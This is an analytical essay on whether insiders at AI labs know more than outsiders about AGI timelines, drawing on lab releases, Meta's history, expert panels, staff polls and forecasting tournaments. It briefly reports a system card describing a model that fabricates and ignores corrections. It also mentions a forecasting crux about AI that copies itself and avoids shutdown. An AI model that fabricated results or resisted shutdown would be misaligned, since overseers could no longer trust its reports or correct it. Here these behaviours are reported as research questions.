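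Safety concerns could make the wait for public access longer again. If we treat Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, as the public counterpart of Mythos Preview, most people got access 105 days after the company's staff did. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra to allow for more safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra's hacking abilities require stronger safeguards during development and before release.

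Competition could also start to discourage labs from releasing models that greatly speed up AI research, because those models would be valuable to rivals. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer on this, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One participant thought labs would hold back their largest models and sell cheaper ones that had learned from them. Buck expects a shift toward keeping models internal to widen the insiders' advantage, though he thinks the advantage will shrink first. His estimate of 2.5 months is therefore for 2026 and may be badly wrong for the years when AGI seems closest.

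A company that released every model immediately would still have private information about how it uses them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from models that do privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research and engineering, whether or not they have been released. If Anthropic and a university have the same model, only Anthropic knows how much independence it gives the model in its own research, how often the work fails, and how much time the model saves. Outsiders can't learn this by using the public version.

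### Unequal access between labs and within them

Because labs release models at different times, insiders at two labs can be about equally informed one month but not the next. When Amodei and Hassabis spoke at Davos in January 2026, each knew about his own company's unreleased work and could use the models the other company had released. Five weeks later, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview and Google's didn't. Comparisons between rival labs are fairest just after both have released their best models, although each will still be training something the other hasn't seen.

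Rumours only partly equalise access. Buck says he often gets "great gossip" about one company from friends at another, and some labs are good at keeping track of their rivals. But insiders can overestimate how far information has spread. Buck has been told that OpenAI wrongly believed other companies already knew about its method for training models to reason.

Researchers who change employers carry more reliable information, since they may have run the experiments themselves. Meta offered top researchers nine-figure sums to leave its rivals (The Decoder, *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*). Contracts may forbid new recruits from sharing documents, but the recruits are unlikely to forget which approaches failed at their last job. So some of what Meta's leaders know about OpenAI's methods probably comes from former OpenAI employees, and it gradually goes out of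 date after they leave.

Access also varies inside a company, because labs restrict some projects to certain teams. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider like him and the chief executive, which still leaves a considerable part that the employee can't see. The chief executive has the widest access but sees much of the research through summaries, while the engineer who built a system may know exactly where it fails but nothing about another team's project. Two people at one lab can disagree about a system because one has seen a demonstration and the other has spent a week fixing the system's mistakes.

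One commenter on Buck and Anders' post argued that someone who could read every internal document would still learn less than a colleague who could run new experiments or question the people who had run them. So a lab researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues and a chief executive interviewed on a podcast may have quite different evidence, even though both are called insiders.

### Meta and the labs it was chasing

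Meta shows how unequal access can be among companies competing at the frontier. Its Llama 4 model fell short of expectations in April 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*. Mark Zuckerberg then spent billions of dollars on researchers and data centres, and put Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge of a new AI laboratory. A year later the laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, which did well on benchmarks but, according to The Decoder, "didn't match OpenAI or Anthropic".

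By July 2026 Wang was telling staff that a model still in training, codenamed Watermelon, had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on benchmarks he didn't specify. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and claimed that on some benchmarks it beat Astra and Anthropic's best public models, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). If the claim is true, Meta had matched Astra in some respects only 39 days after OpenAI began rolling it out. But the French article *Mark Zuckerberg affirme que Meta a atteint le niveau frontière en IA* criticises Meta's announcement for containing no benchmark results.

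For most of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the private models available to Meta insiders were probably worse than the products anyone could buy from OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta insiders did know secrets, including what had gone wrong with Llama 4, but these were more about Meta than about the limits of AI. On a strict reading of "frontier company", it isn't clear that Meta's staff were insiders during that period.

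Zuckerberg's own statements varied over those months. In July 2025 he wrote that "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves were beginning to appear (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 he told investors that Meta had rebuilt the foundations of its AI programme and that the coming year would be important for "personal superintelligence" (Storyboard18, *Mark Zuckerberg signals agentic commerce push and major Meta AI rollout*).

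Then, on 2 July 2026, Zuckerberg told employees that for at least four months, progress on agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Reuters obtained a recording, which Paul and Rozen quote in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. Zuckerberg was explaining why a reorganisation had gone badly. Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people into AI teams, partly because it believed agents would soon make the company more efficient.

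This is better evidence of what a leader believed than most remarks on a stage. Zuckerberg had reorganised a company around his earlier forecast, so he presumably meant it, and he admitted the mistake to his staff rather than to investors. Wang then posted that Zuckerberg had been talking about the whole industry, not Meta's AI work. If Wang is right, Zuckerberg's disappointment rested largely on agent products that outsiders could try for themselves. If Zuckerberg instead meant Meta's agents, he had learned something private about a lab that was behind.

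The original optimism also seems to have been based on public evidence. Zuckerberg recalled that when executives planned the changes in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which any software company could subscribe to. The leaders of one of the world's largest AI labs had apparently based an expensive forecast on such tools, and it was wrong about the next few months.

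Zuckerberg made his biggest bet before the relevant private evidence existed. In *Muse Wonder*, an October 2026 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, he recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to commit $100 billion or perhaps $200 billion, and he hadn't yet seen the new models. He remembered asking Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?" His team had reported progress, but he was mainly trusting Wang and his own prior.

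Comparing Zuckerberg with Amodei in this period is a poor test of what happens when equally informed people disagree. The four disappointing months Zuckerberg described ran roughly from March to June 2026. For nearly all of that time, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, whose overall gains Anthropic judged to be above the previous trend. The general public couldn't use a comparable model until June, so Amodei could have been impressed by a model Zuckerberg had only read about.

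The two men also run companies that collect different evidence. In September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was devoting a significant majority of its computing power to serving people rather than to building AI that can improve itself (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*). A lab that devotes less computing power to self-improving AI will learn less about whether it works. Zuckerberg may have chosen this strategy because he doubted that a self-improvement loop would take off. If so, his prior belief partly determined what private information he would later have.

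Zuckerberg's and Altman's views are also hard to compare because they use "superintelligence" differently. In an essay published in August 2026, Zuckerberg described a "superintelligent" assistant that helps people sleep, train and bake (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*), whereas Altman describes a system that outdoes the best scientists. So Zuckerberg could expect superintelligence soon and still be more sceptical than Altman about what AI will do.

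Meta's Muse Wonder model gave Zuckerberg something closer to equal access, and his views moved only a little. He predicted that Meta's development would "probably feel like it'll go quite a bit faster from here". But he still found it hard to explain why AI could do advanced mathematics when nobody could build a customer-support system that worked reliably for everyone, according to IT之家's *Meta 发布 Muse Wonder 模型，扎克伯格称公司已在 AI 前沿领域追上竞争对手*. Here he is interpreting evidence that Amodei also has. If a lack of access were the only reason for Zuckerberg's caution, catching up should have made him sound more like Amodei. It still might, since a single interview around the launch is too little evidence to rule that out.

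### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun is often the first example people give of an insider who doubts that today's methods will lead to AGI. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, but he wasn't closely involved with its main language models. From 2023 a separate product group developed Llama, while LeCun worked on alternatives in the company's research lab, and he has said he had almost no part in building Llama. He also left five months before the first Muse model came out, so when he spoke at Davos, any inside knowledge he had was at least two months old and came from a lab that was then behind its competitors.

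In any case, LeCun's argument doesn't depend on an internal result. As Kahn reports it, LeCun thinks language models have succeeded because language is easy compared with the physical world. People can plan because they can predict the effects of their actions, and he thinks any reliable agent will need a "world model" that makes such predictions. He doesn't believe that text alone can provide one. His new company hopes to train world models on video by having them predict events at an abstract level instead of each pixel of the next frame.

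LeCun made much the same case in a paper he posted in June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. The evidence he cites is also public. He says that models can write code and pass the bar exam, yet nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. He already accepts that language models do brilliantly on tests, so another high score from a secret model probably wouldn't change his mind, but a language model that learned to run a household might.

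So LeCun's disagreement with Amodei doesn't show that the labs' best secrets fail to persuade people, because he probably hadn't seen them. It shows something narrower, that a leading scientist can spend years at a large AI company without coming to share its main assumption. His reasons for disagreeing are open to anyone who wants to check them. (He also has a commercial interest in them now, since his company will do well only if the world needs something other than language models.)

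### Disagreements inside one company

Comparing colleagues removes the differences between labs, but not those between teams. LeCun and Zuckerberg were colleagues until November 2025, and both knew that Llama 4 had disappointed. Zuckerberg responded by buying more talent and computing power for language models, while LeCun thought Meta was investing in the wrong technology.

A single bad result was compatible with both views. Meta might simply have built Llama 4 badly, a reasonable guess given rivals' success with language models, and a better team might fix that. But if language models were approaching a limit, more money would only delay the disappointment. LeCun had believed something like the second explanation for years, so Llama 4 didn't cause the two men's disagreement. The case does suggest that shared bad news doesn't necessarily bring colleagues closer to agreement when they already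 disagree about its cause.

Comparing Zuckerberg and LeCun is a reasonable test of whether working at the same company produces agreement about methods, and they plainly disagreed. The comparison is less useful for timelines because Zuckerberg hadn't given a date, the two meant different things by their goals, and Zuckerberg, a chief executive who isn't an AI researcher, might defer to Wang on technical matters that LeCun would judge for himself.

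Zuckerberg and Wang are closer to equally informed, since they were discussing the same models at the same meeting. In July 2026 Zuckerberg emphasized the agents' slow progress, and Wang emphasized how well Watermelon was doing. But they may not have disagreed, because agents across the industry could have improved more slowly than Zuckerberg had hoped while Meta caught up with its rivals. Wang also had a reason to be positive, since he had a team to defend.

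Hassabis and Legg are the best-matched pair for access, since both have senior roles at the lab they founded. In December 2025, their forecasts for full AGI were about a year apart. A gap of a decade would have been strong evidence that private information isn't decisive. The small gap is much weaker evidence that it is decisive, because Legg's forecast predates language models and the two men have worked together for so long. Comparing two DeepMind researchers who joined recently from different fields would be a better way to look for the effects of shared private information.

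### Former insiders

Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever both helped found OpenAI and left in 2024, Karpathy in February after a second period there and Sutskever, the chief scientist, in May. Both later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel longer timelines than Altman's. In October 2025 Karpathy said AGI was still about a decade away. A month later Sutskever gave five to 20 years for a system that can learn as well as a person and then surpass people.

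Their access was old by the time of the interviews. Karpathy had left OpenAI 20 months earlier, eight times Buck's estimate of an employee's lead. The most important secret either could have taken with him was probably the early version of o1, which existed while both were at the company. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, more than a year before the interviews, so Patel's listeners could use it too.

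Karpathy's and Sutskever's reasons were also mostly public. Karpathy pointed out that agents couldn't learn continuously on the job. He also drew on his years running Tesla's self-driving research, where an impressive demonstration came long before a reliable product. Sutskever was struck by how much better models did on tests than in ordinary work, and thought they generalised far worse than people. He expected progress to require new research ideas because making the same kind of model bigger would no longer be enough.

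Neither forecast can show how someone would react to what OpenAI's leaders saw in late 2025. If Altman had promising results from an unreleased model, Karpathy and Sutskever didn't have them. Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, which does its own private research, so he may know something that Altman doesn't. He also has a reason to hope that ideas will matter more than computing power, since his company has far less of it than OpenAI.

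Former insiders keep some knowledge that doesn't go out of date quickly. They know how a lab decides what to believe, how often its confident predictions fail and which ideas its researchers tried without publishing them. This may be why people listen to them more than to equally clever outsiders. But they still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Leopold Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in April 2024, about two months after Karpathy, and published an essay that June forecasting AGI by 2027. Karpathy's forecast was around 2035.

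These two are a better match than Karpathy and Altman, since they lost their inside access to OpenAI at nearly the same time. But they had worked on different teams, so differences in what they had seen there might still explain part of the eight-year gap. Karpathy had also watched 16 more months of public progress by the time he spoke. A fairer comparison would be between two people who left the same team in the same month and soon afterwards gave a date for the same milestone.

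## Interviews and surveys of lab staff and outside experts

Most of the forecasts compared so far came from famous people on stages and podcasts. Researchers have also put the same questions to larger groups, including lab staff who answered anonymously. Their results allow some comparisons of how far apart forecasts are, whether insiders differ from outsiders as a group, and who turns out to be more accurate.

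### Twenty-five interviews

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people about whether AI will come to do AI research by itself, an issue on which Amodei and Hassabis disagree. Seven of them worked at a frontier company, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked for nonprofits, a start-up or a big technology company.

Most participants expected AI to become very good at programming first and then take over parts of research under human direction. The current lab researchers mostly thought steady improvement would lead from there to full automation. The academics were divided, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. The former lab researchers had mixed views. Opinions also overlapped across the groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a PhD student doubted that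 current language models could produce an idea that changes a field.

Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished between running experiments and thinking of good ones, and they often expected the second to be harder for AI. The two sides largely agreed on what AI lacked, so their disagreement was about how hard that would be to supply, which is a matter of interpretation.

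One current lab researcher explained in unusual detail how they chose their planning date. They used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that estimates the longest task an AI model can complete, counted in the hours a human expert would need. METR's graph suggested that this length was doubling about every four months, and the researcher guessed that AI might need another five doublings to manage 40-hour tasks. That would take 20 months, until roughly the spring of 2027. METR publishes the graph, so anyone could have done the same calculation. The researcher may also have known private results that pointed the same way but left them out, since anonymity doesn't free an employee to reveal secrets.

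### Why lab researchers and academics differed

Participants attributed the divide partly to causes discussed earlier, such as seeing objections fail at first hand, believers moving to labs, and pressure from investors. They also cited culture. One lab researcher said that the company's leaders brought up self-improving AI themselves and encouraged staff to discuss it. An academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

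Someone who would be embarrassed to mention self-improving AI may never examine the arguments for it. Lab cultures may also differ between countries. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies care mainly about applications, and that people there think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. This is only one person's impression, but if it's right, staff at a Chinese lab could have unreleased models of their own and still express views similar to those of Western academics.

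The sample is too small to show how large the divide is. Suppose, to use invented figures, that six of the seven lab researchers saw a clear path and only four of the nine academics did. Even if lab researchers and academics in general held the same views, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

Some of the gap between the groups could also reflect seniority, since five of the nine academics were PhD students. Field and colleagues found participants through papers on self-improving AI, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. They sought out people who disagreed, but only 14% of those invited took part, and people who don't take the subject seriously had little reason to spend an hour on it.

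The way the researchers classified the answers could have exaggerated the divide. Field identified the themes without a second person checking them. For the charts comparing groups, the team used Anthropic's model Claude to categorise each participant from their transcript. The published example prompt included the type of organisation the participant worked for. When an answer was ambiguous, this might have biased Claude's classification towards the view associated with lab employees or academics. The researchers could easily have checked for this by hiding the employer and having two people classify the transcripts independently.

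The interviews are decent evidence that insiders and academics differ as groups, and better evidence of why they think they differ. They can't show how far apart people's timelines are, because the interviewers had no standard question asking for a date. For the same reason, nobody will be able to score most of the answers for accuracy.

### A panel that gives numbers

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that does collect numerical answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, known as LEAP, and surveys its members about once a month. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public also answered.

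LEAP pays experts about $167 for each survey, plus prizes for accuracy under scoring rules designed to reward honest answers. This makes it a better guide to sincere opinion than a chief executive's remarks to investors.

Across all the questions on which experts could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. To calculate this, they asked each expert for three figures: a median, a low figure that the result had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 25% chance of exceeding. They fitted a curve through the three figures to estimate the person's full range of expectations, then pooled everyone's curves into one. The variance of the pooled curve splits exactly into two parts:

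total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Suppose Ana expects AI to assist with 20% of American work hours in 2030 and Ben expects 36%, each with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The average variance of their individual forecasts is then 64. Each mean is 8 points from the overall mean of 28%, so the variance of the means is also 64. Disagreement therefore accounts for half of the total variance, much as it does in LEAP. Roughly, an expert's forecast tends to differ from the group's average by about as much as the expert thinks it could easily differ from the truth.

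The percentage can change even if everyone's central forecast stays the same. If Ana and Ben became less certain and their standard deviations doubled to 16 points, disagreement would fall to 20% of the total, although their forecasts would still be 16 points apart. Disagreement accounts for 63% of the total among members of the public, and this figure may differ from the experts' partly because the public is overconfident.

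Forecasters answering LEAP's question about work hours disagreed more about later years. For 2025, the pooled forecasts had a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, and disagreement made up 35% of the variance. For 2030, the standard deviation was 22 points, and disagreement made up 47% of the variance. The standard deviation due to disagreement alone therefore rose from about 3 points to about 15. This fits Patton and Timmermann's view that differences in priors matter most for distant years.

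Murphy and colleagues also compared the four professions on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. They conclude that a person's profession explains little of the disagreement and question the popular idea that employees of AI companies are unusually optimistic.

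### Where are the insiders?

This appears to contradict Field and colleagues, but the AI industry is much broader than the frontier labs. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. The rest included people at smaller AI companies, who may have no more access to a leading model than a professor does.

A real difference between lab staff and everyone else could easily go undetected in a group like this. Suppose an employee of one of those five companies would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen economist three times out of four, while the rest of the industry would forecast no faster progress than the economists. A randomly chosen member of the industry group would then give the faster forecast only about 57% of the time. With 76 people in one group and 68 in the other, the statistical test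 that Murphy and colleagues used would miss a difference that small roughly three times in four.

Lab staff were also less likely to respond. People at the ten companies behind the most computationally intensive models made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave their answers about twice as much weight to correct for this, which barely changed the overall results. The correction helps if the lab employees who replied think like those who didn't, which nobody can check.

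Several LEAP panellists skip questions because they have inside information, and no weighting can correct for the missing forecasts. An employee who has just seen a new model's test scores, for example, may be the best person to predict next month's record but may not be free to do so. LEAP therefore probably leaves out some of the forecasts in which private information would have helped most.

The two studies also asked about different things. Many of LEAP's questions concern the spread of AI through society, such as how much electricity it will use or how many American taxi rides will be in driverless cars. An OpenAI researcher has no special knowledge of how fast a city will license robotaxis. Field and colleagues asked about the automation of AI research, where lab staff should have the greatest advantage. Both results could therefore be right, because lab researchers may have distinctive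 views about what AI will be able to do inside a lab but not about its effects elsewhere. To test this, LEAP would need to compare staff at frontier labs with other experts on questions about AI research, and recruit enough staff for a meaningful comparison.

### A question about votes

One of LEAP's best-known early findings was misleading. The first version of the report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid AI progress scenario by the end of 2030, and argued from this that experts expected slower progress than lab leaders did. But the survey had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match in 2030. Critics pointed out that a share of votes is different from a probability.

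Suppose Ana is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Ben thinks there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough that would lead the whole panel to call progress rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both could reasonably answer 25%, although Ana sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

The critics also complained that the slow scenario was hardly slow. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. A panellist who expected much less progress still had to choose it as the nearest match. One of the report's contributors defended the design, saying that the panel understood what "best matching" meant and that other questions covered more extreme outcomes.

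The Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The public's average was 26%, even though the public expected less progress than experts on most other questions. This suggests that the answers depended partly on how people understood the question. The correction doesn't affect the 51% figure or the comparisons between professions, which are based mainly on other questions.

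### The panel's dates for AGI

In the spring of 2026, the panel gave direct forecasts of AGI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. More than half of the panel would also have to agree that such a system existed.

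The median expert saw an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Reports often give 2050 as the experts' date for AGI without mentioning that it assumes AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives a probability of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI would become as likely as not in the late 2050s. This is a rough estimate, because it combines medians that may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

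The lab leaders' latest dates for AI that can match the best people's cognitive work run from 2027 to about 2034. The gap between the leaders and the panel is therefore at least twice as wide as the range among the leaders. Some of the gap must come from definitions, since a lab could have an extraordinary system in 2029 that was too expensive to count, or that half the panel refused to call AGI. Two decades seems too large a gap for definitions alone to explain. But private information and selection would both make the leaders' dates earlier than the panel's, so we can't tell from the size of the gap which is responsible.

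The Institute also asked again about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. Both groups had been watching the same public news, so views can move closer without lab secrets. Most individuals moved by less than one point, though.

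### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Experts and superforecasters agree with each other on most of LEAP's questions. On some of them, they have been wrong together.

In November and December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best AI model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, reaching the forecast for 2030 about five years early. A reader of the Institute's post noted that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the achievement was smaller than it sounds. GPT-5.2's score was still more than double the median forecast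 for 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 nine days before the survey closed, and its staff must have been testing the model for some time before that. An employee who knew the model's scores could have given a far better answer than the median expert, if they had felt free to do so.

A similar thing happened in the spring of 2026, when the panel had to predict the longest programming task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

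Anthropic's staff had known about the model since February, but its test results had been public since 7 April. It is therefore hard to say how much of the panel's error came from lacking private information and how much from ignoring public information.

These cases suggest that private information is valuable for short-range forecasts. They also show that two groups of outsiders can agree and make the same error, like the financial analysts in Barron and colleagues' model. They don't show that insiders in general are more accurate, because nobody has published insiders' scores alongside the panel's.

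Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in a survey about AI progress in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. This is a reason for caution about concluding that people with early dates for AGI have been shown to be right. The article also compares two forecasters, Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely over whether high benchmark scores mean that AI is close to human level.

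### Colleagues judging the same model

Anthropic's staff polls come closer to comparing equally informed insiders. The company publishes a system card with each major model, and since at least Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, some of these cards have included surveys of how employees use or judge the model. The respondents work for the same company and have all used the model, so differences in access matter much less than in a comparison of Amodei with Hassabis.

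The early 2026 poll on Opus 4.6 asked 16 respondents whether the model was a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, or could become one within three months with modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic decided that the model couldn't easily do that job. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says this decision rested mainly on the poll, because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's automated tests.

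Outside readers were uneasy about so much depending on 16 people. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection that only 11 of the 16 gave a strong signal at first. He also worried about groupthink and pressure from colleagues. Follow-up questions can clear up a misunderstanding, but they can bias a result if the pollsters ask them only of people whose answers don't fit the conclusion. It would be safer if someone who didn't know the first answers asked everyone the same follow-up questions.

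The incentives in this poll may have been the opposite of those on a conference stage, because an employee who says in a safety assessment that AI is close to replacing researchers may create extra work and delay a release.

Anthropic polled 18 staff about Mythos Preview, and one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. If the 18 were a random sample, the true share of staff who held this view could be anywhere from under 1% to about 27%. Comparing the two polls wouldn't reliably show a trend, because a few different respondents could change the result.

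Zvi, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, argued that Anthropic was putting the burden of proof in the wrong place. He asked whether the company's evidence ruled out the model being able to replace a junior researcher, and he thought it didn't. A list of the model's mistakes may seem like confirmation to someone who already doubts that it can, but anyone who thinks it probably can may reply that junior researchers make mistakes too. Anthropic's card for a later model, Opus 4.8, at least gives outsiders specific examples to argue about. It describes the model falling short of human researchers, including through fabrication and ignored corrections.

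Staff seem to have differed much more when they had to give a number. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), a blog post and a weak source for this, reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. That means getting between 1.3 and 8 times as much done, a sixfold difference. Some of this difference must be real, because AI helps more with some jobs than others. But people are also bad at judging how long a task would have taken without help, so researchers who had gained equally might still have given very different figures.

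One participant in Field and colleagues' study, who worked at a nonprofit, said that the most useful evidence about self-improving AI would be a direct measurement of its gains inside frontier companies. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author says that he would "radically shorten" his timelines in that case. He complains that almost no information is public about how Anthropic conducted its survey, or even what it asked.

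Here an outsider seems to have named a private fact that would change his forecast a great deal. Anthropic's own staff could check that fact, but the company reached the calmer conclusion that Mythos Preview couldn't yet produce two years of AI progress in one. The two positions are compatible if employees overestimated their gains, or if faster programming leaves them waiting for the same slow experiments. The survey's details would help an outsider judge the first possibility, but to judge the second he would need to know what was holding up the research.

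None of these polls measures a spread of timelines, because their questions cover a model's present abilities or what it could do within three months. Of two employees who both said that Mythos Preview couldn't replace a junior researcher, one might expect a model that could in 2027 and the other in 2040. Outsiders couldn't use the model, so there was no comparison group, and there is no agreed way to check who was right. Anthropic could easily fix part of this in the next poll by asking the same employees for the year by which they think such a model is as likely as not to exist.

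## What happens to disagreement when information is shared

Nobody has shown Amodei and Hassabis each other's unreleased models and then asked whether their predicted dates had changed. Researchers have come closer with less famous people, asking opponents in debates about AI to share evidence and arguments for weeks or months. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also published figures that only their staff could see before, so outsiders can check whether the dispute shrank.

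### A tournament for changing minds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They discussed their reasons in several stages and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

Few participants changed their minds, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that this was true even of the most active. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views.

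Under the theorems on exchanging estimates, people with a common prior who reason perfectly should have ended up much closer to agreement. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially when they would not soon be proved wrong. They point out that people who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that these people overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between their near and distant forecasts could also be reasonable, because someone who thinks the danger will come from AI far more advanced than today's has good reason to be alarmed about 2100 but not about next year.

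Some critics blamed the tournament. They suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and couldn't absorb them in a few months of discussion that also covered a dozen other subjects. The Institute designed a smaller, more intensive study partly to test this.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds. It lasted eight weeks, in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff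 at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

The participants argued on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

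The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median worried participant | 25% | 20% |
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Ratio between the two | 250 | 167 |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the worried group still thought a catastrophe more than 150 times as likely as the sceptics did. Little of this change came from the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned from the news.

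The two sides seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, both groups listed the best arguments for each position, and each group's account of the opposing case was close to the one its opponents gave. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, but they doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem.

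### How much could one discovery change?

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change people's forecasts. Most would have an answer by 2030. Everyone then made forecasts on the 33 most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if evaluators found this, and the other group would worry less if years passed without it. But learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

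That number is easy to misread because it is an average of all the answers people think possible, weighted by how likely they think each is. A consistent forecaster can't expect to be persuaded in a particular direction. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% thinks there is a 20% chance of learning something that would raise his forecast to 1%. Then his forecast should already be at least 0.2%. At 0.1%, he can consistently give such a discovery at most a 10% chance. So a very confident sceptic will always say he expects new evidence to change his mind very little, but he may still change it completely if the evidence surprises him.

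The same caution applies to lab secrets. If someone who expected AGI in 2060 said that seeing Anthropic's unreleased models would probably move his date by only a year, he would mostly be reporting his current confidence, which wouldn't tell us what he'd think after seeing them. The Forecasting Research Institute points out in its summary of the study that people who disagree strongly probably won't find one question that would settle their disagreement, because if they had one, they would already disagree less.

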